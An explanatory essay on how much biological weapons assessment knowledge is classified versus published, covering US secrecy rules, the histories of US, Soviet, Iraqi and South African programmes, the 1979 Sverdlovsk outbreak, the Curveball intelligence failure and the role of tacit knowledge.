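# How Much Biological Weapons Assessment Knowledge Is Classified and How Much Is Published

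## What an assessor needs to know, and who can keep it closed

A biological weapon uses a disease-causing organism, or a toxin made by one, to harm people, animals or crops. Biological weapons assessment means judging how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Intelligence analysts, health officials, academics and the safety teams of AI companies all do this work. Some have security clearances and read government files, while others work from journals, old archives and whatever a company or laboratory chooses to release. How far to trust the estimates of those without access to government files depends partly on how much evidence they are missing.

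No public tally compares the amount of classified biological material with the open literature, and one would be hard to interpret because a single file can matter more than a thousand papers. The material can still be sorted by kind of knowledge. Roughly, the biology is open, while the classified material is mostly about how weapons perform, what rival states are doing now and where defences are weak. Private companies hold much of the evidence on AI systems, outside the government's secrecy system.

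### Why there is no count

In the United States, the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, reports each year on how agencies keep secrets. For a long time it gave a total of new secrets, or "original classification decisions". The total fell from 258,633 in 2005, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), a policy group, to 39,240 in 2016, the lowest since record-keeping began in 1980 (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). The 2016 source noted that these totals were agencies' estimates. They also combine all subjects, so they don't show how many of the secrets concern biological weapons.

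Later figures help even less. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists 1,661 officials in 19 agencies who may create secrets, but an outsider can't tell from that figure what secrets they created.

The US Department of Health and Human Services, HHS (2012), reviewed its classified information and found that it had originally classified about 30 documents since December 2001, including some drafts that it later destroyed. Six were inspectors' reports, which it had since declassified, and most of the others were Food and Drug Administration assessments of possible attacks on the food supply. By August 2012 the department had 13 originally classified documents, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Originally and Derivatively Classified Documents Met Most Federal Requirements* (2013). It also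 had about 700 "derivatively" classified documents, which repeat, summarise or build on information that an official has already classified, and it kept most of these on computer systems belonging to the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense.

So a department full of disease specialists created very few secrets and handled some fifty times as many documents that drew on existing ones. That is consistent with biological secrets originating mostly in defence, security and intelligence agencies, but the evidence is thin, since the 700 may not all concern biology and the figures are more than a decade old.

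### Six kinds of knowledge

| Kind of knowledge | What an assessor wants from it | Where it mostly sits |
|---|---|---|
| General biology | What a disease does and how it spreads | Open journals and textbooks |
| Production and delivery know-how | Whether a given group could make a working weapon at all | Classified programme files, and the experience of people who did the work |
| History of state programmes | Who tried, at what cost, and how far they got | Largely open for programmes that ended long ago; classified for suspected current ones |
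| Threat characterization results | What an agent could do if someone used it as a weapon | Classified government reports |
| State of defences | How well a country would detect and treat an outbreak | General capacity is open; specific gaps are classified or restricted |
| Evidence on what AI systems add | Whether a system makes an attack easier, and for whom | AI companies, with some published studies and some classified data |

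US secrecy rules explain much of the right-hand column. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, which keeps most of biology open. They may classify information in eight categories, several of which match the table's closed rows well: intelligence sources and methods, scientific matters relating to national security, vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. Another category covers information that a foreign government has supplied in confidence. The order treats any unauthorised release of this material as damaging, so an ally's assessment is usually closed when it arrives and remains so.

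Threat characterization is laboratory and analytical work to find out what a biological agent could do as a weapon, so that a government can plan its defences. In the United States, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), a Department of Homeland Security laboratory in Maryland, does this kind of work.

The last row covers the newest and most scattered knowledge. Its central term, uplift, means how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. Suppose 10 in 100 people complete a harmless laboratory exercise using the internet, and 15 in 100 complete it when they also have an AI system. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Neither number means much unless the reader knows who the people were, what the exercise was and how hard they tried without the system.

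The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international bodies helped guide, gives several reasons why this evidence is patchy. A realistic study of AI help with weapons work could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, so researchers often test people on harmless stand-ins for the real task. Testers publish their results in varying detail, or withhold them because they are sensitive. Relevant data is also "often classified", particularly data on states' own use of AI.

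There are signs that governments want to classify more of the testing itself, though the signs so far come from outside biology. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a presidential order of June 2026 that directs US agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations.

### Knowing enough to judge, and knowing enough to act

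A fire inspector has to know which materials burn, how fast smoke fills a stairwell and whether the exits are wide enough, but does not need to be able to burn the building down without being caught.

Assessment knowledge is what someone needs to know to judge how likely and how harmful a biological attack would be, as distinct from what they would need to know to carry one out. It might include how many people a past programme employed, how many years it ran and whether its leaders thought the product worked. An assessor can use all of that without reading the programme's laboratory notebooks. A government can therefore, in principle, publish assessment knowledge and keep secret the knowledge needed for an attack, and an outsider who cannot see the notebooks may be missing less than it seems.

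The separation holds well for history and general biology but poorly for threat characterization. The direct way to find out what an agent could do as a weapon is to repeat some of what a weapon-maker would do, and a report with enough detail for a colleague to check may also have enough for an enemy to copy. Without that detail, readers can't test the conclusion. AI studies have a milder version of this problem. A statement that a system helped novices a little, or a lot, is assessment knowledge. A full account of where it helped and where it failed is more useful to other scientists, but also to anyone looking for the quickest way to make a weapon.

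### Classification

Knowledge stays closed in four ways, and classification is the only one of them with a single rulebook for the whole US government. The rules are still those of the 2009 White House order, which was in force when the Information Security Oversight Office reported in August 2025. An official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold together:

- the official has the authority to classify;
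- the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government;
- the information falls into one of the eight categories;
- the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that its release could reasonably cause.

The classification level depends on the damage expected from disclosure. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause "damage", Secret if it would cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified.

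To read classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's decision that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. People outside government tend to overlook the need to know, which means that someone in the executive branch has decided that the person requires this particular information to help with an authorised government task. A clearance alone therefore gives access to rather little, and a cleared expert on one disease may never see a file on another.

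The power to classify information also varies across government. President George W. Bush gave it to the Secretary of Health and Human Services on 10 December 2001, weeks after the anthrax letters, but only up to the Secret level, in the White House's *Designation Under Executive Order 12958* (2001). A December 2009 list in the Federal Register (2010) kept that limit for health and set the same one for agriculture and the environment, where the heads of the two agencies may not delegate the power to their staff. Of the 1,661 officials who held the power in fiscal year 2024, 694 could classify information up to Top Secret.

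The second of the four conditions, government ownership or control, makes biology very different from nuclear physics. Under US atomic energy law, certain nuclear information is "born classified" even when a private party develops it without federal help, as the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* explained in 2006. The 2009 order has no such rule for biology. If a privately funded scientist discovers something alarming about a virus, and the government neither owns nor controls the work, officials cannot use the order to classify it.

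Another rule makes it harder to count classified and published knowledge separately. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not and that meets the usual tests for classification. A government analyst's assessment of fifty published papers may therefore be secret, even though a professor working independently could write a review article from the same papers. Leaks add to the difficulty because unauthorised publication does not automatically declassify information, so it can be available to everyone and still be formally secret.

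Classified information is meant to be declassified eventually. The usual term is ten years and the usual limit is 25, but officials may keep information classified for longer if it would reveal a human intelligence source or "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction". The second exception is one reason weapons records can stay classified long after the programmes that produced them have ended.

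### Sensitive but unclassified information

Statutes, contracts, export rules or an agency's own markings can restrict the release of unclassified information, which is then usually called "sensitive but unclassified". Reading it does not require a clearance, but an agency may still refuse to release it.

For a long time each agency had its own markings and practices for sensitive but unclassified information. The Controlled Unclassified Information programme was meant to replace these with one system. By the end of fiscal year 2024, about fourteen years after the order that created the programme, only half of the 82 agencies tracked by the Information Security Oversight Office had finished writing a policy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected to finish its own in December 2029. An outsider who asks two agencies for similar material can therefore get different answers,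 even if neither agency claims the material is classified.

These controls mostly don't apply to university research. Export rules generally exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, the government is supposed to use classification in the rare cases where it restricts such research.

### Private withholding

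A company, journal or research group may decide on its own not to publish a finding because someone could misuse it. The usual reason is that the finding is an information hazard, a risk that arises from sharing true information. In biology, these hazards often come from dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause harm. Nearly all of microbiology fits this definition, so US policy singles out a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern", whose results someone could use to cause serious harm with little or no modification. This class includes gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on dual-use research.

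*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes how the Meselson Center at RAND, a US research organisation, decides what to disclose. The lead researcher fills in one form before the centre approves a project and a second within eight weeks of the start or by the midpoint, whichever comes first, then repeats both at the end. Reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales. Most projects should pass quickly. If a score is high, the team may publish its conclusions but withhold methods or data, or, in rare cases, the project may stop.

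The centre relies heavily on self-regulation here, which it concedes can fall short. Federal review of risky biology covers only federally funded work, according to the paper. Classification, for all its faults, has an expiry date and an appeals panel. A private body that withholds a result doesn't have to offer either, and outsiders may never learn that the result exists.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

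The fourth way knowledge stays closed requires no decision. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. For example, one technician's cell cultures may survive while a colleague's die, even though both follow the same written instructions. Officials cannot declassify this knowledge because it isn't written down, and it fades as the people who have it retire or die.

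If a weapon depends heavily on tacit knowledge, published science and even stolen files give an attacker less than they appear to, and an assessor who treats every published result as a usable capability will overestimate what the attacker can do. But assessors usually lack this tacit knowledge themselves, so they have trouble judging how much of it a weapon requires. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can now supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, for example by helping users find out why an experiment failed. They also note that some experts still regard obtaining materials and carrying out complex procedures as serious obstacles for a novice.

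## State weapons programmes and what became public about them, 1940s to 2000s

Most of the public record on biological weapons programmes concerns the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, none of which set out to inform the public. The United States gave up its weapons and released papers over the following decades. The Soviet record came from senior scientists who defected, the Iraqi record from UN inspectors who entered after the country lost a war, and the South African record from a new government's investigation of the old one. These differences matter to an assessor because each kind of source covered only part of a programme.

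### The American files

President Richard Nixon announced the end of the US offensive programme, which dated from the 1940s, on 25 November 1969 at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre in Maryland. His staff had spent six months reviewing the policy, and the government has released their papers piecemeal since. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, gathered them for the National Security Archive, a private research group that requests the release of government documents. He included two copies of the main report to the National Security Council, one released in April 1996 and the other in August 1997, so that readers could compare them, because different passages were blacked out in each.

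The released copy of Nixon's decision also has redactions, and an earlier draft contains the text of one of them. The missing passage is an instruction to the CIA to keep monitoring other countries' biological weapons. This is only one example, but it suggests that redacted text may be unsurprising.

The review papers give a good account of why the programme ended and what was to replace it. The Defense Department planned to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million and confine it to defence. The first annual review afterwards, in 1971, identified only one defensive project that might need to stay classified. It also found US intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programmes inadequate. The State Department's historians have published summaries of papers from the 1969 review in *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, so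 access to this part of the record no longer depends on outsiders' requests for documents.

Congress made public information that the executive branch had not volunteered. In September 1975 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, held hearings on a small stock of biological agents and toxins that the CIA had kept in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. The official account of the programme's end had therefore been wrong for about five years, and the public had no way to know. In 1977 another Senate committee published the Army's history of its part in the programme, with supporting papers on contracts with universities and companies, field trials, and tests on human volunteers.

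Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a 900-page history of the Soviet programme, concluded that Soviet weapon designers had apparently drawn on American papers declassified in the 1970s. US officials moved to reclassify many of those papers in 2001. The Federation of American Scientists summarised this and other findings in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In the late 1960s the United States also ran a covert deception campaign that falsely implied to Moscow that it had a secret biological weapons programme, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake". The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never really ended their programme.

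### Soviet defectors and Kremlin papers

The Soviet programme began in the 1920s and expanded greatly around the time Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It eventually included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, which claimed to be a pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments did not learn the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

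The first was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading institute, who defected to Britain in late October 1989. Britain shared his account with the United States, and neither government announced it. Their ambassadors protested privately in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Events on the Soviet side are known because Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, collected papers that later reached an American archive. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translations of several of them.

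In January 1990, before the protest, the Soviet Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging a little information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict every previous claim that the country had no biological weapons, and the ministry backed down the next day. The day after the ambassadors called, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memo on the programme. Hoffman judges it "very selective" and sees it as evidence that Soviet officials lied to each other, including to their president. The memo was a genuine secret document, but it would have misled a spy who stole it.

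British and American experts first visited Soviet sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected the following year. He later published a memoir, as did Igor Domaradskij, another scientist from the programme. Such memoirs describe a programme's institutes and rivalries in detail that satellite images cannot provide. But each author saw only some of the work, and outsiders could rarely check the rest.

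Leitenberg and Zilinskas studied the Soviet biological weapons programme by interviewing about a dozen former Soviet scientists and dozens of other people over roughly a decade. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, they also used Central Committee papers and declassified US and British documents. They learned far more from the interviews than from official records. They found American intelligence on the programme thin before 1972, "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s, and somewhat better in the 1980s. However, they could judge only the reports that agencies had released, and they acknowledge that an unknown number are still classified, so the agencies may have known more than the released reports show.

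### Inspectors in Iraq, witnesses in South Africa

Iraq revealed its programme under compulsion. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had the right to search for biological weapons, and Iraq told them that its research had been purely defensive. It maintained this until July 1995, when it admitted that it had produced biological agents. In August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted that it had put them into weapons. The inspectors could enter buildings and question staff, which distant analysts could not do, but they still needed four years to obtain these admissions.

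South Africa's apartheid government ran its programme under the code name Project Coast. The country's post-apartheid Truth and Reconciliation Commission held public hearings on it in 1998. Wouter Basson, the army doctor who led the project, then stood trial on charges that included murder and fraud, and a judge acquitted him in 2002. The hearings and the trial made public a lot of testimony about front companies, money and chains of command. Many of the witnesses had reputations to protect or feared prosecution, so assessors have to read their testimony with some care.

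### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Over the next fifteen years spies, émigrés, Soviet officials, a Russian president and a team of academics gave accounts of it. It is the best case for comparing secret and open evidence.

News of the outbreak reached the West through émigrés. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported a germ accident with deaths estimated in the thousands. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, published the American intelligence papers that followed. The CIA had heard from an émigré of 40 to 60 deaths, but its analysts wrote on 15 October that they had too little evidence to blame an illegal weapons store. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was equally cautious two weeks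 later.

Fuller press reports in early 1980 prompted American analysts to re-examine secret satellite images and intercepted signals collected the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

A CIA memorandum from about 1980 called the evidence for a weapons accident at Sverdlovsk "circumstantial" but "compelling". The Soviet government replied in March that people had fallen ill from eating tainted meat. This was plausible because anthrax was endemic in the region and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The city was closed to foreigners, so they could not go and check.

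The weak point in the American explanation was that deaths had continued for nearly two months, which analysts thought was too long for a single release into the air. So they proposed that the first victims had inhaled anthrax and that later ones had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time opponent of biological weapons, to review the evidence. He pointed out that there was no sign of the intestinal disease that contaminated meat should have caused. He also distrusted the sources, who were mostly relaying second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in the city told Meselson that he had noticed nothing unusual.

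Meselson was right about the weak point. Investigators later rediscovered studies from the 1950s indicating that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms, so one release could account for all the deaths without contaminated meat. The secret assessment was right about the cause of the outbreak but wrong about its later course. It also greatly overestimated the deaths, which a US Air Force summary from late 1980 put at between 200 and 2,000.

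Outsiders had another reason for doubt. In a 1982 estimate, US intelligence agencies also concluded that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. Scientists including Meselson eventually traced the supposed toxin to bee droppings. The same agencies had made two accusations against the same government, and most of the evidence for both was withheld, so people without a clearance had no good way to tell that only one was sound.

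In April 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and gave public talks on the 1979 anthrax outbreak. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed every death to eating contaminated meat. American intelligence followed the talks closely. Einsel (1988) reported on the first one to the deputy director of central intelligence two days later, in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*. The following month the CIA produced a Top Secret report subtitled "The Deception Continues". Meselson called the Soviet account "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The account was false, as the people with access to the classified files had concluded.

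After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin told President George Bush privately in February 1992 that an accident at a biological weapons site had caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted the military was to blame. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time, which made his statement more credible, but he was relaying the KGB's account and published no data. The head of his own disarmament committee then questioned whether the military site was responsible.

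The data came from a team that Meselson took to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Local medical officials told the visitors that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. The team instead started with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, as Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) explained in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, read names off gravestones, and obtained notes on 42 autopsies from pathologists who had examined the victims at the time. After dropping three doubtful cases and adding an unidentified man, they had 66 deaths, along with 11 survivors.

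Meselson and his colleagues worked out where the patients had probably spent their days in early April 1979. They had home and work addresses for 66 of the 77 patients, and 60 of those 66 fell within a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line. Some victims lived elsewhere and had come into the area only for army reserve classes that began on 2 April, which helped to date the exposure. Airport weather records showed that 2 April was the only possible date on which the wind had blown along the zone. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site.

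Anyone could check this argument, unlike the CIA's, which included an anonymous report from a Soviet doctor that readers had to take on trust. Readers could study the map of deaths and look for a better explanation. Tainted meat does not cause deaths along a straight line downwind from a laboratory.

But the team held no interviews in Compound 19 and could not say what its staff had been doing when the anthrax escaped. Meselson calculated that the amount released was so small that it could have come from defensive research that the treaty allowed. American intelligence analysts thought it was far larger. William Patrick, who had worked on biological weapons at Fort Detrick for over 30 years, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. Alibek also said that the site had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The epidemiology established where the anthrax came from, but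 evidence about whether the site was making weapons still had to come from insiders.

Not everyone has accepted even the settled part. In 1998 a senior Russian general told a newspaper that professionals "simply laugh" at the story of a military accident, and said sabotage was the most likely explanation.

### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq "has" biological weapons. The United States invaded the following March, and searchers found none. A presidential commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, reported on 31 March 2005. In a letter quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, the commissioners wrote that US intelligence had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They added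 that intelligence on countries such as North Korea and Iran was not much better.

The biological judgement had rested almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. German intelligence handled him, and its officers found him unconvincing. American intelligence did not interview him until after the war, according to WordDisk's encyclopaedia entry *Iraq Intelligence Commission*. The commission blamed a branch of the DIA for not even attempting to validate his reports, according to the findings reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Note 05 WMD 04*. Analysts discounted warning signs that had appeared well before the estimate. The commission thought they were "unduly wedded" to a source who confirmed what they already assumed.

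Those assumptions drew on Iraq's record of hiding a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. In 2002, many analysts therefore took a lack of visible weapons as a sign of more hiding. This was understandable, but it meant that the inspectors' failure to find weapons could hardly have changed the analysts' minds.

Secrecy probably made the error harder to catch. In the Sverdlovsk case, analysts had satellite images, intercepts and accounts from several unconnected people, and these roughly agreed. The biological reporting on Iraq depended on a single person whom hardly anyone could question. Few readers of the estimate would have known that. Outside experts could dispute its conclusion but had no way to learn how little evidence supported it.

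Some better evidence was public. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq before the war with extraordinary access, and they were not finding the weapons plants that US agencies had told them about. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’*, an opinion piece hostile to the war, argues that the inspectors were right, and it is hard to disagree on this point. Iraq had deceived inspectors for four years before 1995, but they could still test a claim about a building by visiting it.

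The commission's mandate did not let it investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence. It found no sign that the agencies had distorted evidence, but the Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that readers could not tell whether analysts had needed more pushing, as the commission recommended, or whether the White House had already pushed them too hard. The failure to check Curveball is well established, but it is much less clear how much political pressure contributed.

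### Conclusions without the evidence

The U.S. State Department publishes an annual report on whether countries, including the United States, are keeping their arms control promises. For current biological weapons programmes, this is often the most direct official statement available to the public. *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) is only 51 pages long and covers nuclear treaties as well as the biological one. It gives the government's conclusions about a country and perhaps a few supporting facts, but not the intercepts, images or informants behind them.

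In 2005 the US State Department charged that Moscow "continues to maintain an offensive" biological weapons programme in violation of the treaty, as the Arms Control Association reported. By 2012 the department said it was "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations. The change may reflect new information, analysts' loss of confidence in old information after Iraq, or diplomats' preference for softer language. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* attributed the 2012 wording to the Obama administration's policy preferences. That is a conservative think tank's interpretation of a Democratic administration, and readers cannot confirm or refute it from the published text.

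In the 2025 report, the United States described a Chinese offensive programme that ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and complained that nobody had verified its dismantling, according to The Washington Times (2025). That complaint does not show whether the United States has any evidence that the work continued.

Publishing only conclusions also makes accusations easier to dismiss. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* records that when the 2021 edition came out, a Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman dismissed it for its "lack of any conclusive evidence". Given the Soviet record, her complaint deserves little sympathy, but the report did lack such evidence.

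Disputes inside the government occasionally let outsiders see some of the evidence. In 2005, senators considering John Bolton's nomination as ambassador to the United Nations argued over whether intelligence had supported his earlier statements about biological weapons work in Cuba. Without such a dispute, outsiders can judge an official finding only by the agencies' record, which includes Sverdlovsk, yellow rain and Curveball. Given that record, they should adjust their estimates in response to a finding, but by less than its confident wording suggests.

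### What the public record is good for

The open record covers the organisation, scale and dates of ended programmes well. An assessor can learn which ministries ran the Soviet programme, roughly how many institutes took part and when it expanded. The record also leaves no serious doubt that all four governments meant to have biological weapons. Their reasons are sometimes much harder to determine. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish why the Soviet Union built such a large programme, or whether its intended target was the United States, China or Europe.

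Published coverage of technique is uneven because it depends on who talked. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Carus 2014), a review of the same history, notes that most of the people interviewed for the book were bench scientists and their managers. The book therefore covers research and bureaucracy in detail. Carus found almost nothing in it on the weapons themselves or the plans for using them, and called this ironic given the book's title. Carus also found nothing on the laboratories that served the Soviet intelligence services or on the Ministry of Agriculture's programme. For several projects, research for the book uncovered only code names.

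The historians also corrected some false beliefs. For example, they concluded that the Soviet Union had never put a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile into service, contrary to earlier claims. Such a finding may be more useful than another technical document for judging how dangerous the programme was.

Much of what remains closed is in Russia. Disclosing information about the old offensive programme is a crime there, the most important sites are still shut to outsiders, and the government again denies that the programme existed. Historians have learned more about the early decades, and reviewers praised Anthony Rimmington's *Stalin’s Secret Weapon* (Hurst Publishers) for its work in Russian archives. For the later period, even published material can be removed. Lynne Rienner Publishers (2018), introducing a study of Russia's current biological activities, describes a meeting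 at which the defence minister told Vladimir Putin of plans for weapons based on new principles, including "genetic" ones. The government deleted the remark from the public transcript after people in Russia and abroad expressed concern. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, it is still uncertain whether Russia ever fully dismantled what it inherited.

The United States and its allies also withhold information. The DIA deleted the names of senders and recipients from many of the cables it released about Sverdlovsk. Informants' identities remain secret, as do most technical files from the weapons programmes, especially those on delivery.

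All four of these programmes became public after an unusual event, such as a defection, a defeat or a change of government. A smaller or luckier programme might have left no public record. The number of known cases is therefore a minimum for how many states have tried to make biological weapons, and nobody outside government can say how much higher the true number is.

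## Why production and delivery knowledge stayed closed longest

A dangerous organism in a laboratory is far from being a weapon. Someone still has to produce enough of it and get it to many people while it can infect them. Governments have let a great deal about the organisms become public, but very little about production and delivery.

Keeping production and delivery knowledge secret does almost no harm to medicine. Doctors and vaccine researchers need to know how a disease spreads and how to treat it, so classifying that knowledge would harm patients, but hardly any civilian needs the results of a weapons trial. The main exceptions are outside assessors who want to know how well the old weapons worked, and agencies have little reason to release files for them.

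Governments also own most of this knowledge because they ran the tests that produced it. Universities and drug companies had no reason to test weapons. Results from weapons trials therefore easily meet the ownership condition for classification, which much of biology does not.

Production and delivery also make the difference between an infection and a mass-casualty event. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, defines a working biological weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. In Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, she wrote in reply to reviews of her book that "an agent alone is not a weapon." By her definition the American and Soviet programmes succeeded, but those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did not, even though Iraq had put agents into weapons.

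She also leaves out the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, a religious group in Oregon that spread salmonella in 1984, because they aimed only at local contamination. Their attack still made people ill, so keeping delivery knowledge secret can't prevent every biological attack. It helps mainly against the largest ones.

### Twenty-five, fifty and seventy-five years

US secrecy rules single out this knowledge. A 2003 version of the presidential order on classification, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, let officials classify information about "weapons of mass destruction" without specifying their development, production or use. The White House order of 2009 added those terms.

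The declassification deadlines for this knowledge are also longer. Under the 2009 order, a classified record of permanent historical value is automatically declassified after 25 years unless an agency head exempts it on one of nine grounds. One ground is that the information would help someone develop, produce or use a weapon of mass destruction. An interagency appeals panel has to approve the exemption, according to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*.

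After 50 years, normally only the exceptions for human sources and "key design concepts" still apply. Records covered by these exceptions can stay closed for 75 years, or longer if the panel agrees. For a paper written in 1969, when Nixon ended the American offensive programme, the 25-, 50- and 75-year deadlines fall at the end of 1994, 2019 and 2044.

Some production records have probably passed the 50-year mark without qualifying for the longer period. The phrase "key design concepts" fits a nuclear bomb better than a production process. Agencies and the panel have to decide what it covers, and outsiders see only the records that are released.

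Agencies have reason to be slow to declassify, because a release is hard to reverse. An agency head must personally approve the reclassification of each document, and the government must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. Soviet weapon designers had apparently already used old American papers by the time officials moved to reclassify them in 2001.

### Skills that civilian industry shares

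Outside the archives, the boundary is much less clear. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Eden and colleagues that nearly every part of a biological weapon, including the buildings, the equipment and much of the production process, can have a legitimate scientific or pharmaceutical use. Nuclear inspectors can watch the fuel cycle, a known series of steps that turns uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material, but biology has nothing comparable. Several attempts to draw a clear line between civilian and weapons work have failed.

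The Biological Weapons Convention has the same difficulty because it bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The same material may therefore be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intentions. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book, found it "amazing" that the legal definition depends on whether the owner's lawyers can think of another excuse.

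A government can therefore classify its trial results, but not the skills that people in ordinary industries use at work. How much this weakens secrecy depends on how well those skills transfer to weapons work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they transfer poorly. According to a George Mason University summary of her views (2024), even a comprehensive understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents "does not easily translate" into weapons expertise. The historian Alex Spelling, who also reviewed the book, concluded from it that biologists have trouble transferring their expertise even between civilian specialisms. If so, the overlap with industry may do more to hide a weapons programme than to help it succeed.

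### Programmes with money and documents

The history of state programmes is the main evidence that written information isn't enough. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that a programme could gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail, because success also depended on management, organisation and the social setting of the work. Her 2014 book of the same name drew on more than a decade of research, including two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan on the former Soviet programme and interviews with people who had worked for the United States or the Soviet Union.

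The American programme lasted almost three decades and had its own research, production and testing sites, but it never produced a weapon that suited the military's needs. The Soviet programme started 20 years earlier, yet by the 1960s it had achieved only about as much as the American one.

Part of her explanation is tacit knowledge, which she divides into two kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins. People could put the first kind into words, but it usually emerges only when they work side by side. The second kind is too complex or too unconscious to put into words, and passing it on takes long collaboration. The American and Soviet governments met long delays and repeated failures when they moved weapons work between sites or teams, even though each had its own paperwork.

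The same thing has happened with nuclear weapons. In the early 2000s the United States tried to reproduce a material for its Trident warheads after many of the relevant specialists had retired, and it ran into technical problems and rising costs. Secrecy wasn't the obstacle, since the government was entitled to read its own files.

Tacit knowledge is only part of her argument, and poor organisation may matter as much. The American programme had low priority and went through several reorganisations. It had no one like General Leslie Groves, who had kept political leaders informed and supportive of the atomic bomb project, so its projects stopped and started. Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. Secrecy made work harder in covert programmes, because staff had to hide much of what they did from each other as well as from outsiders. Some Soviet staff faked results.

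Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore gives the Biological Weapons Convention more credit than most analysts do. Critics usually complain that the treaty, which has no inspectors, merely drove programmes underground. She agrees that hidden programmes are harder to detect, but thinks hiding also made their scientific work worse.

Kathleen Vogel, then a researcher at Cornell University, made a similar argument about the people who assess weapons. In a 2013 talk that Patel summarised, she said that analysts inside and outside the US government concentrated on codified knowledge, which people can write down, and forgot the tacit knowledge that a weapon also required. Georgia Tech's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, a notice for a talk on her book, lists Soviet anthrax work and Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories among her cases.

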